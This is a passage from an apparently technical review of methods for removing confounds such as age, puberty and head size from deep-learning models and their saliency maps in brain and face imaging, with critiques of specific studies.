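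Kwon, You and colleagues (2024), in *The role of cortical structural variance in deep learning-based prediction*, used a deep network to estimate the ages of 115 fetuses. Brain volume, surface area and folding all increase strongly during pregnancy. With gestational age held fixed, fetuses with larger brains and surface areas had higher gaps (predicted minus actual age), but the overall depth of the folds and the degree of folding showed no significant relation to the gap. This suggests that the network's errors depend more on size than on folding. The estimates for both folding measures were positive, though, so a larger study might find that folding is also related to the gap, but more weakly than size.

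Some studies don't control for confounders when assessing which features a model relies on. *Brain ageing in schizophrenia* reports raw correlations between predicted age and anatomical features to indicate how much each feature contributes. Cortical thickness had an average correlation of −0.46 and surface area −0.22. But predicted age follows true age, and the cortex thins with age, so a region's thickness could correlate strongly with predicted age even if the model didn't use it.

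Adjusting the brain-age gap for age also doesn't justify calling it "accelerated ageing". *Individual variations in 'brain age' relate to early-life factors* compared people's gaps with how fast the gaps changed between repeated scans, controlling for age, sex, scanning site and head size. In UK Biobank, the gap explained 0.2% of the variance in the rate of change, and the relation was slightly negative. A second sample showed no relation. Two people of the same age may have different gaps because their brains have differed since early life.

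A study can also correct the gap for age but explain the uncorrected prediction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of genetic variants and causal biomarkers associated with brain aging*, trained a network on UK Biobank scans, corrected its gap for age, and used integrated gradients to map which voxels mattered to the predicted age. A map of the corrected gap would have been identical, because the correction subtracts a number that depends only on the person's age, not on the voxels. They concluded that low volumes in the fornix and the lower part of the thalamus, two structures deep in the brain, are key predictors of a high gap. But they averaged absolute values, so the map can't show whether lower or higher values raise the prediction. Separately, they found that the two regions share much of their genetic basis with the gap, which is evidence of a connection.

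## Removing a confound from the saliency map of a trained network

An analyst can relabel a latent feature by computing a partial correlation, but a saliency map comes from the gradients of a trained network, which contain no term for age to hold fixed. Zhao and colleagues introduced a method in 2019 that instead finds the latent features related to the confound and then blocks them.

The first step takes one latent feature at a time and fits a regression across all the training images:

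f_j = β₀ + β₁·s + β₂·z,

where f_j is the feature, s is the network's score and z is the confound. If β₂ differs significantly from zero (*p* < 0.05), the feature varies with the confound even among people with the same score, and the method marks it as confounded. With several confounds, the regression includes all of them, and one significant coefficient is enough to mark the feature.

The second step uses the chain rule. A voxel affects the score only through the latent features, so the gradient at voxel *v* is a sum over them:

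∂s/∂Iᵥ = Σ_j (∂s/∂f_j)·(∂f_j/∂Iᵥ).

Each term multiplies the feature's effect on the score by the voxel's effect on the feature. The corrected map uses

Σ_j b_j·(∂s/∂f_j)·(∂f_j/∂Iᵥ),

where b_j is 0 for marked features and 1 for the rest. The usual algorithm for computing gradients, back-propagation, works backwards from the score to the image, so Zhao and colleagues call their version partial back-propagation. In practice they add a layer that holds each marked feature at its value for the scan in question, then compute an ordinary saliency map.

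The correction can brighten a region as well as dim it. Suppose that at one voxel the marked features contribute 0.5 to the gradient and the unmarked ones −0.4. The ordinary map shows 0.1 there, and the corrected map shows 0.4.

### Blobs, HIV and adolescence

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on two groups of 512 synthetic images. Each image contained four blobs, generally wider in the second group. The ordinary map highlighted all four. The researchers then treated the widths of two blobs as confounds, and the corrected map highlighted only the other two. This was an easy test because the blobs lay in separate quarters of the image and each latent feature could respond mainly to one of them, whereas age and disease often change the same structure in a brain.

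The second experiment used scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 controls, who were six years younger on average. The network classified them with 73% accuracy. The regression identified 804 of the network's 4,096 latent features as related to age, and blocking them reduced the saliency at the posterior ventricles. Zhao and colleagues note that this fits the known widening of the ventricles with age, but they also cite evidence that HIV speeds up brain ageing. If it does, HIV may widen the ventricles too, and blocking a feature that measures them would remove the effects of both age and HIV.

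In the third experiment, a network identified the sex of 674 people aged 12 to 21 with 89.5% accuracy. The girls were further into puberty, so the researchers controlled for puberty stage. Saliency then fell in the frontal and inferior parietal regions and in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. What remained was mainly in the temporal lobe. Puberty stage, like head size, is a mediator here, so the corrected map is meant to show how boys and girls differ at the same stage of puberty. Earlier studies had often found the caudate to be proportionately larger in females, so the lower saliency there could mean that puberty explains this difference or that the method removed a real difference.

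### Sex differences before adolescence

In *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the method to 8,144 children aged nine and ten from the ABCD cohort. Their network identified a child's sex with 89.6% accuracy, and with 87.3% accuracy in a subset of boys and girls matched on head size. They controlled the map for puberty stage, age and socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic status didn't differ significantly between the boys and girls, so including it mostly created another chance for the test to mark a feature.

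The corrected map was more concentrated than the original. Its ten most important regions were the insula, pallidum, putamen, amygdala, hippocampus, parahippocampus and four parts of the cerebellum. Yet Adeli and colleagues found that puberty confounded the cerebellum more than any other region. The maps can't show how much the cerebellum's saliency fell, because the researchers rescaled each one separately, and they warn against comparing values between maps. If the 2019 maps were also rescaled separately, the changes at the ventricles and caudate are only changes relative to other regions.

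Four of the ten regions (the insula, the amygdala and two cerebellar lobules) didn't differ significantly in volume between boys and girls. Adeli and colleagues suggest that the network picks up finer differences in shape. These regions could also be suppressors, which gradient maps tend to highlight.

Accuracy was about the same at each of the three puberty stages with enough children to test, between 88.9% and 90.1%, and Adeli and colleagues conclude that puberty did not affect it. But the network could still have used signs of puberty. Among less developed children, those signs would help it recognise boys but also make it mistake girls for boys, so overall accuracy could stay the same. The errors fit this pattern, since the boys it misclassified were further into puberty than other boys, and the girls it misclassified were less far along than other girls.

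### What the test marks and misses

In the synthetic experiment, the test marked every feature that responded to the two confounded blobs, but it also marked several that responded to the other two. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the test being deliberately sensitive and say the *p*-value threshold sets the trade-off. Another likely reason is that the regression controls for the network's score, which is a collider because all four blobs affect it. Among images with the same score, one blob tends to be narrower when another is wider. If the score were the sum of the four widths, the test would mark every feature. The real score levels off near 0 and 1, which makes it more like the group label and weakens the effect.

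Controlling for the score can also hide a confound. Suppose that several hundred latent features each measure how old a brain looks, with independent random errors, and the score is their average. The errors cancel in the average, so each feature equals the score plus an error unrelated to age. The age coefficient is about zero, and the test marks only one feature in 20, by chance. The corrected map would look much like the original, although the network relies entirely on signs of age. Replacing the score with the true diagnosis in the regression would avoid both this mistake and the false positives in the synthetic images.

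Even then, the test can discard good markers of disease. The table shows which of the four invented features, A to D, the test would mark for age in samples the size of the HIV and pre-adolescent studies, assuming the score matches the diagnosis exactly.

| Feature | Correlation with diagnosis, age held fixed | Correlation with age, diagnosis held fixed | Marked with 345 people | Marked with 8,144 people |
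|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.29 | −0.06 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.33 | −0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| D | −0.14 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |

Feature C has the strongest relation to the disease once age is held fixed, but the test removes it at both sample sizes because it also varies with age. Feature B barely varies with age, so the test keeps it in the smaller sample. In the larger sample, the test removes all four features and the corrected map is blank, because the correlation with age needed to remove a feature falls from about 0.11 with 345 people to about 0.02 with 8,144. A rule based on the size of the correlation would at least not become stricter as the sample grows.

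Some features are also marked by chance. With 4,096 tests at *p* < 0.05, up to about 170 of the 804 marked features in the HIV study may have had no relation to age. Adeli and colleagues used the same threshold for three variables without correcting for multiple tests, so a feature unrelated to all three had roughly a 14% chance of being removed from the map. They chose this lenient threshold to catch as many confounded features as possible.

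Even a sensitive test can leave a confound in the saliency map if it checks features one at a time, because many weak relations to the confound can add up. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, a second network predicted healthy people's ages from an ordinary network's latent features, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with their true ages. Zhao and colleagues could have run a similar check on the 3,292 features they kept. If those features together still predicted age well, the corrected map would not be free of age's influence.

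The brain studies can't show how often these errors occur, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, notes that the correct map is usually unknown. It adds that plain gradient maps are noisy and can miss important regions when the score has levelled off, because small changes to the image then barely change the score. Partial back-propagation starts from the same gradients, so it has both weaknesses.

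### The network still uses the blocked features

Munroe and colleagues define fidelity as how well an explanation reflects the inner workings of the model. Partial back-propagation gives up some fidelity by design. The HIV network computed its scores from all 4,096 features, but the corrected map leaves out 804 of them. A hospital that wanted to know whether the network relied on age could wrongly conclude from the faded ventricles that it did not.

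The corrected map doesn't describe a network without the blocked features either, because training set the remaining weights while those features were available. Suppose a network has three latent features:

f₁ = disease + age + noise,  f₂ = age,  f₃ = noise,

and its score is f₁ − f₂ − f₃, which equals the disease signal exactly. This network has already removed age from its prediction. The test nevertheless marks f₁ and f₂, since both vary with age among people with the same score. Only f₃ remains, so the corrected map highlights the source of the noise and nothing related to the disease.

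Blocking a feature doesn't fully remove its influence on the map. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one feature on the score depends on the values of the others, and the added layer keeps the marked features fixed at each person's own values. Two people with identical unmarked features but different ages could therefore get different corrected maps.

Adeli and colleagues defend removing confounds after training by arguing that matching the groups beforehand rarely removes them completely, and a network can use what is left. This criticism of matching is fair, but blocking features changes only the saliency map, and the network can still use all of the confound. The corrected map is best treated as a source of hypotheses about where the disease acts and shown next to the original map and a map of the blocked features. Both studies included maps of the confound's effects, which are useful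 to an auditor.

### Later methods

Zhao and colleagues suggested that future work could control for confounders during training. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) did this for the same pre-adolescent task, with 10,686 ABCD scans. The cerebellum was among the ten most important regions for an ordinary network but not for one trained to control for puberty. In the 2020 corrected map, by contrast, four of the top ten regions were cerebellar. The two studies used different networks, so the method of control may not be the only reason for the difference.

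Other recent work still starts from a trained network. Nerrise and colleagues control for age when they label features and don't delete any. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a whole layer instead of testing each feature separately. The analyst supplies the true outcome and a list of other variables, such as age, sex and scanner settings. ICON estimates how much of the layer's variance each of these explains and how much is left unexplained. When variables explain some of the same variance, ICON assigns the shared part to the strongest contributor.

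In simulations with known answers, ordinary regression coefficients and a similar measure gave irrelevant variables three to seven times as much importance as ICON did. ICON's rule for shared variance favours short lists of important variables, so a short list is weak evidence by itself. Rane and colleagues therefore used retraining to check one ICON result, which suggested that a network for detecting binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on sex. Accuracy fell from 60% to 53% when they retrained the network on a subsample where sex and binge drinking were unrelated. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the drop still supports the ICON result. ICON doesn't produce a saliency map, so it can show that a network relies on sex but not which parts of the brain the network uses to infer it.

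Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the trained encoder but refit the last layer with the confound as an extra input:

expected outcome = constant + effect of the image + effect of the confound.

An analyst can then compute a map for the image effect alone. Unlike partial back-propagation, this doesn't discard a feature just because it varies with age. Feature C, for example, would keep a substantial weight.

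Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove that regressing the confound out of the latent features after training generally leaves some bias. For example, a network might estimate a 70-year-old's brain age as 75 and raise the predicted risk accordingly. Subtracting the average effect for 70-year-olds would still leave the extra risk from the five-year difference, which the map would show as an effect of disease.

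They tested the refit on UK Biobank scans, predicting heavy drinking after resampling the training data so that heavy drinkers tended to be younger. On test data where age and drinking were unrelated, the uncontrolled network's AUC was about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data. The refit recovered most of the loss, but only when they refit the last layer on scans from people who weren't in the encoder's training data. Regressing age out of the features recovered little. The refit assumes that the image and the confound have separate effects that add up, and it can't separate them if the confound can be predicted perfectly from the scan. Like retraining, it produces a different model.

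## Training a model without the confound and explaining it again

One way to control for a confound is to train a new model whose predictions depend less on it, and then explain that model in the usual way. Blocking features in a saliency map, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged, so its predictions can still depend on the confound.

### Adversarial training

CF-Net, which *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* introduced in 2020, adds a second predictor to an ordinary image classifier. One predictor uses the encoder's latent features to predict the diagnosis, and the other uses them to predict the confound, for example age. Training repeats three steps:

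1. Adjust the encoder and the first predictor to make the diagnoses more accurate.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the second predictor to raise the squared correlation between predicted and true age.
3. Hold the second predictor fixed and adjust the encoder to lower that correlation.

The encoder therefore minimises

diagnosis error + λ·corr²(age, predicted age),

where λ sets how much accuracy it may give up to hide age.

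Steps 2 and 3 use only people with the same diagnosis, such as the healthy controls. If the features had to be unrelated to age across everyone, even a perfect marker of the disease would fail that requirement, because patients are older. Among controls the diagnosis doesn't vary, so a perfect marker doesn't vary with age and meets the requirement.

The first test used people with HIV and younger controls, as in the earlier experiment with partial back-propagation. A new predictor estimated the controls' ages from each network's features. Its estimates correlated with their true ages at 0.12 for CF-Net and 0.95 for an ordinary network. On a subset matched for age, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and controls) was 74.2% for CF-Net and 68.4% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network missed many of the younger people with HIV, recognising 36% of them, compared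 with 63% for CF-Net.

The ordinary network's map highlighted areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum. CF-Net's map put more weight on the precentral and postcentral gyri, which control movement and process touch, and on the temporal lobe, the amygdala and the hippocampus. Like partial back-propagation, CF-Net can still discard a real effect of HIV on the ventricles, because ventricle width varies with age among controls.

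In the second test, CF-Net classified 674 adolescents by sex while controlling for puberty stage. The researchers had to choose whether to hide puberty among the boys or among the girls. Accuracy for the less developed adolescents rose from 79.5% to 87.8% when they used the boys but fell to 78.2% when they used the girls, probably because few of the girls were at an early stage. The ordinary model's map included the cerebellum and parts of the parietal lobe, whereas the map from the version that used the boys showed only subcortical regions. Partial back-propagation, applied to a sample of the same size and age range, had dimmed the caudate, which is subcortical, and left mainly the temporal lobe. The two corrected maps may overlap, since the hippocampus and amygdala are subcortical structures within the temporal lobe, but they aren't interchangeable.

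Retraining can produce a different map because the new network can combine features in ways the old one didn't. For example, with the diagnosis held fixed, the invented features A and C have covariances of 0.50 and −0.50 with age, so their sum has zero covariance with age. The sum still has a covariance of 0.40 with the diagnosis. Partial back-propagation would block both features, but CF-Net could use their sum, and its map would then highlight both.

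Feature A would be on that map even though it has almost no relation to the disease among people of the same age. A is a suppressor, because the network uses it to cancel the effect of ageing in C. A network whose only input is a scan must estimate age from the scan before it can subtract that effect, so a bright region on the map of a "confounder-free" network may be there because the network uses it to estimate age.

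### Layers that subtract the confound

A network that receives each person's age can subtract its effect directly. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, designed a layer that does this between the network's ordinary layers. During training it fits a regression for each latent feature,

feature = β₁·confound + β₂·diagnosis + remainder,

and passes on the feature minus β₁·confound. Including the diagnosis in the regression stops the layer from removing differences between patients and controls that only look like effects of age.

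The test of the new layers used 2,000 synthetic images in two groups. Two of the blobs in each image had a strength between 1 and 4 in the first group and between 3 and 6 in the second. Another blob followed the same ranges but counted as the confound. A network that ignores the confound has to guess when the first two blobs' strength is between 3 and 4, which happens in a third of the images, so it can be right at most 83.3% of the time. The ordinary network reached 94.1%, which it could only do by using the confound. With the new layers, accuracy fell to 82.8% when the network processed the images in batches of 1,000, and to 83.4% with all 2,000 at once. In batches of 200 it was still 89.5%, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of β₁.

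In *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made the regression coefficients trainable weights of the network, so the coefficients no longer depend on a single batch. They classified 1,262 brain scans from three sites into four diagnostic groups, with site, sex and age as confounds. Their version averaged 51 to 52% accuracy across the groups, compared with 41 to 46% for the original layer. An adversarial network averaged 26 to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its outputs correlated with age about as strongly as the uncorrected network's. Adversarial training apparently works poorly with several confounds at once.

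Shah and colleagues found that the trainable version's penalty setting was hard to tune and its results were unstable between runs. Their 2025 layer instead updates the regression after every example. When they gradually faded the confound out of synthetic test images, their network's accuracy hardly changed, as expected if the network doesn't use the confound.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Vento and colleagues published saliency maps. The subtraction alone would change a map little, because the subtracted term depends on the person's age and not on any voxel. A map would change mainly because training with the subtraction produces different weights.

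### Age as a covariate in a generative model

A generative model works in the opposite direction from a classifier, since it predicts the scan from the diagnosis. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, write each scan as

scan = average scan + diagnosis × disease map + age × age map + noise,

where the noise can be correlated between voxels. To classify a new person, the model subtracts the part of the scan that age predicts and works out which diagnosis makes the rest more likely.

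They trained the model on grey-matter images of 100 people with Alzheimer's, with an average age of 77, and 336 controls, with an average age of 44. It classified 88.1% of people correctly with age included and 87.4% without it, a difference of about three people out of 436. But the disease maps were very different. The map highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus in particular when the model included age, and mostly showed ageing when it didn't.

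In a least-squares model, leaving age out adds an error to each voxel's estimated disease effect. The error equals the average age gap between the groups multiplied by the effect of one year of ageing. The gap here was 33 years, so the uncontrolled "disease map" showed the effect of Alzheimer's plus 33 years of ageing.

Accuracy did not reveal the problem because the age gap between patients and controls was the same in the test folds as in the training folds, so signs of age were just as useful for classifying people in both. A test on patients and controls of similar ages might have revealed it, as it did for the ordinary HIV network, whose balanced accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 68.4%.

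The disease map shows how anatomy varies with disease, and it is more stable than a saliency map. It comes from an ordinary regression at each voxel, so correlations in the noise don't affect it. Those correlations do determine how much weight the classifier gives each voxel, so Mauri and colleagues provide a second map of the weights to show what the classifier uses. The two maps correspond to activation patterns and weights, respectively.

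### A latent direction unrelated to the confound

Deep generative models can also show anatomical changes, but removing age from their latent features makes it harder to rebuild a realistic scan. In *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) leave the confound in the latent features and search for a single direction unrelated to it.

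They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of latent features and then rebuilds the image from the list. A direction is a set of weights on those features, and the weighted sum gives each person a score *z*. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ·(−|r(*z*, target)| + η·|r(*z*, confound)|),

where r is the ordinary correlation across the images in a batch. The first correlation pulls the direction towards the target and the second pushes it away from the confound. Further confounds each add a term of their own. Liu and colleagues set η to 2 for control and to 0 for no control, so the two versions are otherwise trained alike.

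To see what the direction means, the researchers start from the average list of latent features, move along the direction in equal steps, and use the network to rebuild an image at each of eleven points. Subtracting the first image from the last gives a heatmap. It shows how the anatomy changes as the score rises, for example whether a nose gets shorter or longer, which a gradient map does not show.

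Requiring the score to be unrelated to the confound limits how well it can track the target. Rescale the target *t* and the confound *c* to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *r* be their correlation. Then

*t* = *r*·*c* + √(1 − *r*²)·*e*,

where *e* is the part of the target that the confound doesn't predict, also rescaled. A score that has no correlation with *c* can only correlate with *t* through *e*, so its correlation with the target is at most √(1 − *r*²). It reaches this ceiling only if it equals *e*, up to a change of sign and scale. If age and diagnosis correlate at 0.50, for instance, no score that meets the requirement can correlate with the diagnosis at more than 0.87. CF-Net has no such ceiling, because it applies its requirement within one diagnostic group.

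The first experiment used 8,000 images of grey circles, in which larger circles tended to be darker. Brightness was the target and radius the confound. The magnitude of their correlation was 0.668, so a score uncorrelated with radius could correlate with brightness at 0.744 at most. Without control, the score correlated at 0.992 with brightness and 0.668 with radius, and moving along the direction that darkened the circles also enlarged them. With control, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.013, and the radius looked constant. CF-Net came close, at 0.732 with brightness, and the layer of Vento and colleagues reached 0.612. A method that removed radius from the latent features reached 0.729, but its reconstructed circles were blurred, with an average error of 0.062 compared with 0.008.

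If the latent features are uncorrelated and equally variable, moving along the direction changes each part of the image in proportion to its covariance with the score. For a score at the ceiling, features A to D would change in the proportions 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.10. These are the numerators of their partial correlations, so the heatmap is then a kind of partial correlation for images.

The loss doesn't guarantee that the latent features have this form, though. Suppose the two latent features for the circles were brightness and radius, each rescaled. The score brightness + 0.668 × radius is unrelated to radius across the images, but every step along its direction makes the circle both brighter and larger. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with the circles by using a variational autoencoder, which pushes latent features towards being independent and equally variable. The two studies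 of real people used ordinary autoencoders. A simple check would be to estimate the confound from the rebuilt images and see whether it changes along the direction.

### Prenatal alcohol and children's faces

Heavy drinking in pregnancy can alter a child's face, but the effect of light or moderate drinking is less certain. Liu and colleagues studied three-dimensional images of the faces of children, almost ten years old on average, from the Dutch Generation R cohort. The mothers of 755 children had drunk during pregnancy and the mothers of 760 had not. The two groups differed in many other ways. For example, 89% of the exposed children were of Western ethnicity, compared with 43% of the unexposed children, and the exposed children had a lower average body mass index (BMI).

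The table shows how control changed the score's correlations in this study and in a second one, on cognition.

| Study | Score's correlation with | No control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Alcohol exposure (target) | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Faces | Ethnicity | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Faces | BMI | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| Faces | Mother's age | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Brains | Cognition (target) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Brains | Age | −0.73 | −0.04 |
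| Brains | Years of education | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Before confounders were controlled for, the heatmap linked alcohol to a narrow nasal bridge, deep-set eyes and narrow cheeks. The first two are common in Western populations, and the third is associated with a low BMI. These effects disappeared after controlling for ethnicity, BMI, sex, and the mother's age and smoking. The new heatmap showed a shorter nose with a turned-up tip and changes around the lower eyelids. These changes resemble the facial signs of fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, and earlier work using conventional statistics had found similar effects.

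The ceiling explains little of the drop from 0.40 to 0.12. Ethnicity and exposure correlate at about 0.48 in these children, so controlling for ethnicity alone would still allow a correlation of up to 0.88. Most of the original association was confounding, and the faces contain only a little further information about exposure. Some of the remaining 0.12 may also be confounding. Multiplying each confound's leftover correlation by its correlation with exposure and adding the results gives about 0.05, which is a rough upper estimate because the confounds overlap. That would leave a weak association of at least 0.07, which is more believable because it agrees with earlier studies. The controlled model's AUC was 0.58, which is too low for diagnosis.

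### Cognition and grey matter

The second study used data from 2,395 people in the Rotterdam Study to look for the grey-matter pattern associated with general cognitive ability, as measured by a battery of tests. Older participants tended to do worse on the tests (a correlation of −0.51). When the model was trained without controlling for age, its score correlated more strongly with age than with cognition, although it had been trained only to correlate with cognition.

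Without control for age, sex and education, the heatmap showed that people with higher cognitive scores had more grey matter across much of the cortex and in the thalamus and hippocampus. With control, it showed this only in the hippocampus and the superior parietal gyrus, at the top of the brain. Liu and colleagues interpret the remaining pattern as a direct association between these two regions and cognition.

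That interpretation is too strong. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in cognition, and in 2,395 people it wouldn't differ significantly from zero (*p* ≈ 0.14). Age could also explain much of the correlation, since the score still correlated at −0.04 with age, and multiplying this by −0.51 gives 0.02.

The method produces a heatmap however weak the association is, because moving in any direction through the latent features changes the rebuilt image. The researchers displayed only statistically significant changes, but a significant change in the rebuilt images is not evidence that the score is related to cognition. When almost no association remains, the heatmap still shows what the score measures, even though the score is barely related to the target. Hippocampal volume may well matter for cognition, but this heatmap adds very little evidence that it does.

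The researchers could run a permutation test by shuffling the cognitive scores among people of similar age, sex and education, retraining the model many times, and counting how often the same two regions appear. Until someone does that, the result to report is the fall from 0.48 to 0.03, which suggests that nearly everything this model had found was due to the confounds. A different model might still find a weak association that this one missed.

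### Removing too much

These methods may remove some information that the classifier should use. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that a prediction unrelated to the confound generally estimates something different from a regression that includes the confound as a control variable. Suppose brain shrinkage raises the risk of a disease regardless of what caused the shrinkage, and age causes some of it. A regression that controls for age keeps the whole effect of shrinkage, but a prediction that must be unrelated to age can use only the shrinkage that is unusual for a person's age. A 60-year-old and an 80-year-old with typical shrinkage for their ages therefore get the same score. The proof applies when the prediction must be unrelated to the confound across the whole sample, as in Liu and colleagues' loss, but not when this is required only within one group, as in CF-Net.

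Giving a deep network age as an extra input doesn't solve this. When Pfeuffer and colleagues tried it with the UK Biobank scans, the network could not separate the effect of the image from that of age, because a flexible network can reproduce much of age's effect from the scan. Mauri and colleagues' model is simple enough to avoid the problem.

*Artemis* (2026) may remove too much signal. It learns a gate for each brain region that weakens the signals most tied to demographic variables. On Alzheimer's data from ADNI, the gates suppressed signals in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and the classifier relied on motor and subcortical regions instead. The paper presents this as the intended result, but the medial temporal lobe is where one would most expect to see Alzheimer's. In the ADNI sample described earlier, patients were only half a year older than healthy participants.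 If the groups in this study were as well balanced, suppressing signs of age would remove information about the disease while correcting very little confounding.

Zhang and colleagues got a different map on ADNI with their network, which separates disease features from features for age, sex and site. The map highlighted the amygdala, a lateral ventricle and parts of the frontal lobe when the network distinguished mild cognitive impairment from healthy ageing. Their training loss rewards the disease features for predicting the diagnosis and the other features for matching age, sex and site, but no term penalises the disease features for containing information about age. Their correlation tests suggest that the features separated anyway. They support the map by showing that it agrees with the clinical literature, but this is weak evidence here because ageing also enlarges the ventricles. They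 show no map from a network without the separation.

Comparing maps from models trained with and without control for the confound requires a baseline, because maps can also change for unrelated reasons. When Mauri and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict age, the maps of what the models used differed between methods and changed with the number of training scans. To get a baseline, an analyst could train several ordinary networks and several that control for the confound, using different random starting weights. The difference between the two sets of maps is informative only if it is larger than the differences within each set.

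## How the method of control changes the result

Researchers often control for a confound by feature-wise regression or by matching, and these two methods can give very different results on the same kind of scans. Sex classification shows this clearly, because men have larger heads on average and a classifier can do well from head size alone. (Head size is arguably a mediator here, as explained earlier, but many researchers want to know which differences remain without it.)

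### Regression and matching compared

Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, trained classifiers to predict a person's sex from the grey matter volume at each voxel. They used two separate samples, each with 1,292 people for training and 322 for testing. Women and men had similar ages in both samples, but similar head sizes in only one.

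| Control during training | Accuracy on the age-matched test set | Accuracy on the size-matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Feature-wise regression | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Matching | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Matching and regression | 85.7% | 92.6% |

The uncontrolled classifier did much worse on the size-matched test set because head size no longer helped it. It tended to mistake women with large heads for men and men with small heads for women.

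The poor results after regression have a less obvious cause. Suppose that a region is larger in men than in women with the same head size, by an amount δ. A regression on head size alone, fitted to both sexes together, attributes part of δ to head size, because most people with large heads are men. If average head size differs between the sexes by *d* standard deviations and the sample is half women, the difference that remains after the correction is

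δ / (1 + *d*²/4).

The paper's test statistics imply that the gap in head size between men and women (*d*) was about 3 in the age-matched sample, so the regression would have left only 31% of any real difference between men and women with equal head sizes. Other studies report gaps closer to 1.9. The gap was probably larger here because both samples came from one pool of people, and the size-matched sample took many of the men with smaller heads and the women with larger ones, leaving fewer of them for the age-matched sample.

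The fitted line is also too steep, so it subtracts too much from people with large heads, and a man with a very large head starts to look like a woman to the classifier. The errors in the age-matched test set fit this pattern. The men the classifier recognised had smaller heads than those it misclassified, and the women it recognised had larger heads than those it misclassified. Both differences were significant. Wiersch and colleagues report no evidence of head-size bias after regression, but these differences show a bias in the opposite direction.

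A rough calculation suggests that over-correction could explain most of the loss. If the voxels could separate men and women of equal head size with 86% accuracy, the correction would reduce a linear classifier's accuracy on the age-matched test set to about 62%. The observed accuracies were 86.7% after matching and 61.8% after regression. Part of this agreement may be luck, because the same calculation predicts about 84% for the regression model on the size-matched test set, where the actual accuracy was 73.0%. It correctly predicts that the regression model improves on that test set, because the excess subtraction affects men and women equally when their heads are the same size. It also predicts that regression will do little in a sample that is already matched, as the last row of the table confirms.

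An analyst can avoid over-correction by including sex in the regression but subtracting only the head-size term. Lu and colleagues' layer treats the diagnosis similarly.

Head-size bias can also affect what people conclude from a classifier's mistakes. Earlier studies found lower accuracy for transgender people and suggested that their brains differ from those typical of their birth-assigned sex. If their head sizes fall between the averages for women and men, a classifier that relies on head size would also be less accurate for them. In two new samples, the classifier trained on matched data was right for 90 to 93% of both transgender and cisgender people. But the uncontrolled classifier also did well for transgender people. Their head sizes in these samples were typical of their birth-assigned sex, so the earlier results remain unexplained.

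Wiersch and colleagues do not report which brain regions their classifiers used and leave that question to future work. Their results therefore show how the method of control changes accuracy, but not how it changes an explanation.

### Which regions come out on top

For a ranking of regions, the best comparison comes from Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*. They measured 116 regional volumes in 444 men and 444 women and corrected them for TIV in four ways:

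- Scaling stretches or shrinks every brain to the same overall size and keeps only the local differences in volume.
- The proportions method divides each volume by TIV.
- The power-corrected method divides each volume by TIV raised to a power, which the researchers estimate separately for each region.
- The residuals method is feature-wise regression.

They then checked whether each sex difference agreed with the one they had found in an earlier sample, allowing for sampling error.

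| Correction | Regions larger in men | Regions larger in women | Results that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 0 | 45% |
| Scaling | 3 | 104 | 62% |
| Proportions | 12 | 64 | 74% |
| Power-corrected | 26 | 24 | 95% |
| Residuals | 25 | 25 | 91% |

Replication averaged 68% for the scaling and proportions corrections and 93% for the power and residuals corrections. High replication doesn't prove that a correction is right, though. More than half of the results that replicated after the power and residuals corrections were findings of no clear difference.

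Dividing by TIV fails because many regions don't grow in proportion to the head. If a region had the same volume in everyone, it would take up a smaller share of a larger head, so it would look larger in women, whose heads are smaller on average. Crus II, part of the cerebellum, comes close to this. On the right side, TIV explained only 2% of the variation in its raw volume but 25% of the variation in its share of TIV.

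The left Crus II moved from one end of the ranking to the other. In the raw data it had the smallest significant sex difference, with men ahead by 0.25 standard deviations. After scaling it had the largest, with women ahead by 0.93. The right parahippocampal gyrus ranked first in the raw data, where men were ahead by 1.61. After the residuals correction, the largest difference was in the left Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound, with women ahead by 0.32, although the raw volume was larger in men. The right hippocampus was larger in men in the raw data, larger in women by 0.80 after scaling, and larger in men by 0.12 after the power correction. (The last two figures are averages over both samples.)

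The residuals method also over-corrects, because it fits one line to both sexes. The gap in TIV was 1.86 standard deviations, so the formula above implies that only 54% of a real difference would remain after the correction. The remaining sex differences were all small, at about 0.3 or less, and some should probably be nearly twice as large. They would still be much smaller than the raw differences. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues found a similar pattern in their earlier sample, in men and women matched on TIV.

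### How much of the difference is head size?

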